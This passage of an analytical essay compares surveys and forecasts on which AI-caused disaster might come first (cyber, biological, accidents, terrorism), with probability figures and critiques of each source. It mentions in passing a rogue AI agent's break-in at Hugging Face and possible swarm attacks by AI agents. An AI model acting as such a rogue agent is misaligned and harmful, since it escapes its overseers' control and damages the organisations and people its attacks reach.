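The definition of catastrophe raises the figures further. An outcome qualified if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more than that each year. This suggests that losses accumulated over time could count. In 2025 the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled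 crime, and five years at that level would exceed $100 billion. If AI caused most of those losses, an expert might reasonably call the total catastrophic even without a single large disaster.

The 24 answers also shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and the survey didn't ask anyone for the combined probability. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and treating those 18 as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85% or more.

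The paper acknowledges that its panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that worried experts may have been more likely to take part. The panel is also not independent of other sources used here. Many of the paper's authors took part as experts, and the author list includes Casper and Chin. The survey is good evidence that people who study AI risk take misuse and dangerous abilities very seriously, but weak evidence that the true probability is close to 21%.

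### Which causes forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute came much closer to asking which disaster would come first. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments.

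The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the median answers gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters. These results are rough, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

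The panel most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, which presumably includes most biological attacks, were in a lower group.

This supports putting cyber ahead of biology for the first event, at least if 50 deaths are enough to count as a disaster. It also adds the danger of accidents that involve neither misuse nor rogue AI. For example, a faulty model could cause a hospital system to give thousands of patients the wrong dose. If the invented table included such accidents at a rate of 0.3 disasters a year, they would have a 48% chance of coming first, and cyber's chance would fall from about 62% to 32%.

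The low death threshold also helps explain why transport accidents are on the list. A single crash can kill 50 people, but hardly any crash could do $100 billion of damage. If the threshold were a million deaths, transport accidents would almost certainly not be included.

The forecasters also answered before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's summary doesn't list rogue AI as a separate cause, and a disaster caused by a rogue agent might count as a cyberattack or an infrastructure error. The survey therefore can't show how people would rank rogue AI after the summer's incidents.

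Experts gave much larger disasters much lower probabilities. The institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. With slow AI progress, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance by 2030 and a 1% chance by 2050. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, those chances rose to 1% and 5%.

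The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The forecasting panel gave roughly a 16% to 18% chance that AI would cause any event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21% chance to one category alone by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths. Part of the difference is probably that the Delphi panel also counted damage to democracy and privacy, and perhaps accumulated losses. It also reported averages instead of medians, which may explain more of the difference. The forecasting panel's answer is the better guide to the chance of a single event.

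It also included forecasts of losses from ordinary cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI had already doubled since 2022. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and gave a 25% chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Many respondents expected deception, such as fake videos and personalised messages, to cause much of the increase. Millions of AI-assisted frauds could therefore cause nearly $100 billion in damage a year without any single catastrophic event.

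### Predictions about the first terrorist attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower subject. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October, ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two imaginary scenarios.

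In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper says he thinks people can predict what kind of attack a major AI attack will be and what kind of model it will involve. He defines "major" as exceeding the figures in California's law. He expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, because companies and government institutes worry most about these areas. He thinks the model will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

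Writing such predictions down before anything happens is useful because after a disaster people tend to believe they saw it coming. But the prediction about the model rules out very little besides a closed model with good safeguards, and if terrorists succeeded with a closed model, many people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be easier to test if an independent group rated each model's safeguards in advance.

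The study also excludes bombs, guns and vehicles, the means terrorists use most. An AI-assisted bombing that killed 60 people next year would meet the casualty threshold but fall outside the study's scope.

Casper thinks the risks are credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and that something will eventually happen. He is more confident about hacking than about biology or chemistry, where less research is public and no major incident has yet occurred, but he cites a case in India in which attackers consulted models about making poisons such as ricin. In terms of the rate model, he thinks the rates are no longer close to zero. He gives no probability for each kind of attack, so we can't tell from his view which is most likely to come first.

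### How earlier forecasts turned out

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. He saw a substantial risk that this would happen within two to three years, that is, by July 2026.

The evidence for Amodei's forecast is mixed. He was right that models would quickly become much more useful in this field. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons. But he had also warned that "many more" people would be able to attack, and the evidence for that is poor. The Boston trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. No large AI-assisted biological attack took place, but this doesn't refute him, because he forecast an ability and gave no date for its use, and because a forecast of "substantial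 risk" is almost impossible to prove wrong.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and DNA screening was compulsory.

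Most of the forecasters expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but testing soon showed that a model released in April 2025 already had. If their conditional estimate was right, the yearly risk had already risen fivefold. But their mistake about timing is also a reason to doubt that estimate. The test was easier for AI to pass than they had assumed, and passing it may also mean less help for a novice in a laboratory than they had assumed.

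The 1.5% is close to the invented biological rate of 0.02 a year, but it covers every human-caused epidemic of that size, including laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. Even if the whole 1.5% came from AI-assisted attacks, a biological disaster would still be much less likely than a cyber disaster to come first in the example.

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review by a technology investor, predicted an AI-driven cyber incident severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to call an emergency meeting. Such a meeting is easy to observe, whereas the damage from an attack may remain in dispute for years. Scheduled meetings wouldn't count, since the UN Security Council already holds debates on AI. But governments might call an emergency meeting after an attack that alarmed them and did little damage, so the prediction could come true without a catastrophe.

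By September 2026 Amodei was warning about a swarm of AI agents, which was more than speculation after the break-in at Hugging Face. Casper thinks that large swarm attacks on important companies or infrastructure might not need models much more powerful than Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right, attackers wouldn't have to wait for another year of AI progress, and the remaining obstacles are mostly access, control over the agents and the strength of the defences.

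### Doubts that any of these is near

*25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026), an essay in the American security publication The Cipher Brief, argues that the next global shock is unlikely to be a huge terrorist attack, a cyberattack or a pandemic. It describes nuclear weapons as a greater danger, because some world leaders have become more casual about them and the public has lost its fear of them.

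Several of its arguments apply to the rate model because they describe things that would lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. A chemical or biological attack is so complicated that security services have many chances to discover it. AI will give them more, for example by flagging unusual travel or purchases of ingredients. Warnings about cyberattacks that would paralyse whole cities go back at least to 2010, and defences have improved since then. Developers produced COVID-19 vaccines quickly, and AI might shorten the next pandemic by speeding up vaccine development.

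The essay accepts that AI will also help attackers, who could use it to make diseases more virulent. Its case against a pandemic is the weakest, because even a fast vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and COVID-19 killed millions of people despite the fastest vaccine programme in history. The argument about detection is stronger for a group that has to buy materials and recruit helpers than for a state laboratory or an AI agent inside a company.

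Sceptics can also point out that people have warned of AI catastrophes for years and none has happened. How much this counts depends on the rate they are arguing against. If the invented total of 0.32 disasters a year had applied throughout 2025 and 2026, the chance of no disaster in those two years would still have been 53%. At three a year, it would have been about one in 400. The absence of disasters is therefore strong evidence against the view that catastrophes would be frequent by now, but almost no evidence against the view that one will happen every few years.
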